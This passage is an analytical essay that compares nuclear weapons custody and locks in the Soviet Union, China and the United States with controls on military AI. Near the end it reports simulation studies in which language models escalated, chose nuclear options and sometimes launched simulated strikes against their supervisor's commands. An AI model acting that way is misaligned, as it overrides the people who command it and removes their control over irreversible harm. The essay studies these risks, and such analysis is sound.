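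China might have political control instead. The army belongs to the Communist Party, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) quotes an April 2026 government report that describes nuclear command as "highly centralized" under the Central Military Commission, the party body that runs the armed forces. A party that controls its generals so closely might also be slow to let software make the generals' decisions. But it might equally prefer software to generals, since software has no political ambitions. Nothing published so far settles which tendency is stronger.

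Chinese military writers have warned that AI could weaken their country's nuclear forces by helping an enemy find missiles on land and submarines at sea, according to The Washington Times (2024). This danger is as much a reason to acquire military AI as to limit it, so the warnings are not evidence of caution.

There is better evidence of civilian safeguards. RAND reported that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, which American policymakers were still discussing. According to a column in Jewish World Review, the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. These facts are weak evidence about the army, but they count against the assumption that a country with no American-style directive has given AI safeguards no thought.

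So it is right to be wary of treating a missing safeguard as proof of recklessness. But this doesn't establish that another safeguard exists, and the Soviet case suggests that even if one does, it may be weak. The army base that General Armenopolov inspected in 1976 was part of a tightly controlled system, yet its warheads seem to have been kept from leaving more by flat tyres than by the rules.

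### Controls that protect the ruler

Soviet central control worked much better against disobedient officers than against the people at the top. Something similar may be true in China. In July 2023 the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, lost its commander and its political commissar after an anti-corruption investigation. Their replacements came from the navy and the air force. Kristensen and colleagues think the purges make the leadership unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times.

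In early 2024 American intelligence officials reported that some Chinese silos had lids that would not open properly. Party control of the Rocket Force had evidently not prevented shoddy work. But the investigation into corruption probably led to repairs, and in April and May 2024 satellites photographed camouflage covers over more than 30 silos in one field. A campaign partly about loyalty therefore seems to have fixed an engineering fault. (A missile that cannot leave its silo is, of course, very safe.)

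An AI system could also be obedient without being reliable. RAND discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Developers can use this to discourage dangerous answers or to teach party ideology. A model that never contradicts the party could still mistake a fishing boat for a warship, so its owners might regard it as well controlled even though it is no safer for the boat's crew.

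American leaders protect their authority too. Chris McGuire, who worked for NSCAI and then at the White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that "pressing the button must stay with the president", although he wants AI throughout the rest of the nuclear command system. When he suggested in 2021 that the government rule out AI for nuclear decisions, Defense Department officials found the idea odd and asked why anyone would do that.

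In 2026 the department was also negotiating with Anthropic, an American AI company, over fully autonomous weapons. By McGuire's account, the company did not oppose such weapons in principle but argued that the technology was not ready. This argument about accidents came from outside the chain of command. In press coverage of the dispute, a Pentagon spokesperson restated the policy that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons. The department thus accepted a limit that kept power with the president but negotiated over one sought by a supplier.

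This fits the idea that governments choose controls for the sake of their own authority, but it is only one dispute, and the idea cannot explain everything. Directive 3000.09 also requires testing, and more testing after a system changes. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior White House official for arms control, points out in the same interview that the United States changed its warhead designs to prevent accidental explosions. Governments do adopt protections against accidents, but they seem to need more persuading to do so, and crashes involving nuclear weapons helped persuade them.

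### One sentence in November 2024

The leaders who made the most important agreement so far on AI and nuclear weapons also gave up very little authority. In June 2024 the United States wanted to use its talks with China to rank the risks of military AI, exchange information on how each side tested its systems, and get a commitment to keep humans in the loop for nuclear command. In November President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, stated that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

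| Year | Government | Position on human control of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States | A human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions |
| 2022 | Britain and France | Their own versions of the American commitment |
| 2022 | North Korea | An "automatic" strike if an attack endangers the command system |
| 2024 | United States and China | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons |

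Both governments put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, but Vaddi, who worked on nuclear policy in the Biden administration, says, "I wouldn't call it an agreement." Ford, who once performed the duties of the State Department's under secretary for arms control, calls the subject "low-hanging fruit" in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026). He thinks national leaders were always unlikely to give a computer their own authority to fire.

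The joint statement of 2024 is also narrower than the American one of 2022, which covers the information that reaches the president. A command system with nobody like Lieutenant Colonel Petrov to question a false alarm could satisfy it, as long as a human leader made the final decision. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher cited by the Modern War Institute at West Point, has complained that governments rarely make clear whether "human in the loop" includes assessing early warnings.

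Still, the statement is evidence that outsiders can misjudge a rival's reluctance. In 2021 NSCAI noted that Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say their country would make such a commitment. It recommended an international pressure campaign if Russia and China refused. China made the commitment three years later. The commission had also explained that an unverifiable promise could be useful, because a government that believes its rivals are not building risky command systems has less reason to build one itself.

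Since then the United States has gone further in its own law. According to Vaddi, Congress has referred to "positive human actions" in carrying out decisions on nuclear use, which could mean that both the president and a theatre commander have to act.

Progress with China has been slower. President Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. In July, Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which neither country would have to wait for a joint programme. Sheehan warns that without some view of each other's work, leaders will assume that the other side is giving up safety to win a race. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use an AI dialogue planned for September to consider slowing development of the most advanced AI.

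### What speed does to control

China's nuclear forces now look somewhat like the Soviet ones of the mid-1960s, when most warheads were in storage but a new generation of silo missiles was on the way. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 620 warheads and keeps nearly all of them apart from their launchers. China has a central store in the Qinling mountains, and an "equipment inspection" unit at each regional missile base looks after and moves the warheads for the surrounding brigades. These custodians belong to the Rocket Force, the same service as the missile crews, much as the Twelfth Main Directorate belonged to the Soviet missile service between 1959 and 1974.

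China has also built 320 silos for solid-fuelled missiles, which can launch quickly. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 of the silos. The brigades at the silo fields would probably fit the warheads there, whereas for other brigades this happens at the base. If so, the men who operate China's silo missiles would do work that custodians did for Soviet ones.

Analysts disagree about whether China already keeps any warheads on missiles. The Diplomat (2025) reports that analysts now believe China mounts some of them in peacetime. Kristensen and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they do not consider the alert drills and loaded silos proof of it. Their estimate exceeds 600 warheads only because they assign up to 160 to the new silos. Even if China had mounted all 160, about three quarters of its warheads would be elsewhere.

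The direction of China's nuclear posture is clearer than its current state. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* reports the Pentagon's disclosure that China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024. The Pentagon thinks China wants to be able to launch on warning, which China calls an "early warning counterstrike". A Chinese government white paper, quoted by the Miami Herald, confirms only that China is improving its early warning, command and control, and "rapid response".

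In a November 2021 exercise, a Chinese launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The usual procedure was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his men to launch from where they were. Nobody outside China knows whether the battalion had nuclear or conventional missiles. The exercise is a small example of how a short deadline shifts a decision towards the commander at the scene.

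Kristensen and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. A nuclear attack on China would probably follow a period of tension, which would leave time to fit the warheads, and the silos may simply make the force harder to destroy. Soviet planners also seem to have counted on a long crisis, yet they put warheads on their silo missiles, probably before central blocking was ready. If China does mount its warheads, it will matter most whether its locks are ready first. China asked for information on PALs in the early 1990s, which suggests that at least some of its officials have long thought about this.

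Speed is already affecting how militaries choose targets with AI. Ford cites press reports that an operator using Project Maven, an American system that identifies targets, could approve 80 an hour, compared with 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. One account describes operators rapidly agreeing with the software: "Accept. Accept. Accept." In Gaza, the Israeli army's Lavender program reportedly helped list 37,000 people as possible targets, and some officers treated its output as if a human had made the decision.

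Ford says he cannot judge from outside whether these reports are fair, and a good system might need little correction. Formally, nothing has changed, because a person still approves each target. But a human check on software can remain in the rules after it has become little more than a formality. A Soviet store could not lose its function as quietly, because a warhead was either behind the fence or outside it.

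Humans sometimes exercise control in advance. A warship under missile attack can switch its close-in guns to automatic, so that they fire without further human approval. The captain decides beforehand when this is allowed, which is a kind of predelegation to a machine. NSCAI accepts the same principle more widely, holding that once a human has authorised an attack on a group of targets, the system can carry out the remaining steps. NSCAI would require more frequent human approval in a city than under the sea.

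Speed can also strengthen control. Ford argues that an American president with only minutes to respond to a nuclear attack has a fairly limited set of prepared options, and that software could quickly work out the effects of a different one. The president might then exercise more judgment than the present system allows. This seems right for planning, as long as the staff leave the time saved to the president.

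### Automation and the fear of decapitation

McGuire holds that only Russia has automated its nuclear decisions, and that it did so because "they don't trust their people to use the weapon". He thinks the United States has less need for such a system because it is confident that its officers would obey. In a note, NSCAI allowed for the same motive and thought that a political agreement would do little to change the mind of a leadership that trusted machines more than people to carry out a launch.

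Both overstate the precedent if they mean Perimeter, since a few officers probably kept the decision to launch. The Soviet Union did automate much of the launch, largely because it feared losing Moscow, while the United States responded to a similar fear mainly with predelegation. One example of each is too few to show that governments delegate when they trust their officers and automate when they don't.

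Recent evidence is mixed. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and has been vaguer than the United States or China about human control, but this is little evidence of how it uses AI in the rest of its forces. North Korea declared in 2022 that if an attack endangered its nuclear command, a strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately". This may mean that a computer would launch the strike, or that officers have a standing order to do so. According to the Modern War Institute, some American analysts have recently argued for an AI-enabled "dead hand", so the idea's appeal is not limited to governments that distrust their armies.

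McGuire's reasoning implies that China's leader should want automation, because he clearly distrusts many of his generals. Instead, he has publicly committed himself to human control. This may be partly because China fears decapitation less, or at least expects some of its missiles to survive in tunnels under the mountains. A leader who distrusts his officers might also distrust the engineers who write the software. The commitment cannot be verified, however, and better American missile defences could make China more anxious about its ability to retaliate.

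Fear of a decapitation strike therefore seems to make leaders look for someone or something to act in their place. An outsider can't predict whether they will choose a machine or a general, because the choice depends on too many other factors.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A custodian could refuse General Kulikov because a warhead can be in only one place, and he had nothing to fire unless the base released it. But a government can copy an AI model onto thousands of drones and still have the original, and a thief can copy it without anything going missing.

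Running a model only on computers at headquarters, which units reach through a network, resembles central custody because headquarters can cut off any user. But if an enemy jams the network, loyal units lose access too. A model on board a drone would keep working, but it is much harder to recall. Armies will presumably face the old choice between control and readiness. The sea may again be the exception, since the Modern War Institute expects nuclear-armed states to find autonomy most attractive under water, where communication is poor.

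The two technologies also differ in how often they are used. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so keeping one locked causes little inconvenience in an ordinary week. Military AI is useful only while it is running. If operators had to request a code for every image, they would soon find it a nuisance or enter it out of habit. The eight zeros on the Minuteman panels suggest that a code can become a formality even on a weapon that is rarely used. But constant use also exposes problems that might otherwise stay hidden, whereas Soviet officers could go for years without learning that their trucks would not start.

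Private companies build much of AI technology, as Fujimoto and Benz point out, following Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, in their 2026 paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They add that AI needs less physical infrastructure than nuclear weapons and changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. A company that supplies a model can set terms for its use, as Anthropic has tried to do. The Atomic Energy Commission was once in a comparable position because it held bombs that the military services wanted, but it was a public body acting under a law, and a company has no such standing. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download gives up most of its ability to enforce limits.

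The biggest obstacle to the comparison is that some AI safeguards shape what a system does. According to the Modern War Institute, nuclear security mostly means controlling people, while AI safety also means controlling a system that may behave in unexpected ways. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments from 2024 in which five language models played national leaders in a simulation. All five showed some escalation, and most sometimes chose violent or nuclear options. In a 2025 study of twelve models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Today's models are much more capable and may behave differently. But a coded lock would not have changed the results of these experiments, because the researchers were authorized to use the models.

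This also makes AI safeguards harder to check. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for a model's behaviour. NSCAI suggested that weapons could keep tamper-proof records of their actions for inspectors to examine if they suspected a violation. Such records would help after an incident, though a software update could make them a poor guide to how the weapon would behave afterwards.

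The lesson about speed holds up best despite these differences, because commanders want to act before an enemy does whether they use drones or missiles, and the evidence from targeting supports it directly. The warning against equating a missing safeguard with recklessness also holds up, and is probably more important for AI because the alternatives to that safeguard are harder to see. The point about rulers' authority applies to who may give an order, but helps little when a system misunderstands one. The link between fear and automation is the weakest because it rests mainly on one Soviet system that was less automatic than its reputation suggests.

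### The case against the analogy

Someone could accept all of this and still think the nuclear comparison does more harm than good. The phrase "Permissive Action Link for AI" suggests there is a device to find. It could lead governments to spend money on keeping out unauthorized users when the greater danger may be that authorized users rely on a system that fails. The history is also limited, since two countries made most of the choices under similar pressures and the Soviet half of the record depends on a handful of witnesses. Almost any lesson about rivals drawn after the fact will fit two cases.

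The comparison may also direct attention to the wrong weapons. Ford worries less about AI in nuclear command than about AI in conventional war between nuclear powers. Software that looks for the most effective conventional strike might choose a headquarters or missile unit that also serves the enemy's nuclear forces, and the enemy could mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack. The war could then become nuclear even if every nuclear weapon were properly locked and humans controlled every decision to use one.

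Fujimoto and Benz admit that the analogy is imperfect but defend it, arguing that the dangers are comparable in scale, that nuclear arms control offers the longest record of enemies agreeing on measures they could verify, and that AI researchers already understand the basic ideas. That record is a good reason to study treaties but a weak reason to study PALs, which neither superpower let the other inspect. The familiarity of the ideas is also a problem, because people who think they know how a nuclear lock works may feel that they understand an AI safeguard too.

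The analogy seems worth keeping only to help analysts ask who in a rival's system can act, who can stop them and what happens when the link to the centre fails. There are better models for designing safeguards. In the same chapter as its note on PALs, NSCAI suggested an agreement on autonomous systems similar to the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for warships and aircraft that met constantly. The new agreement would deal only with how the machines behave when they meet, and each side's software would stay secret.
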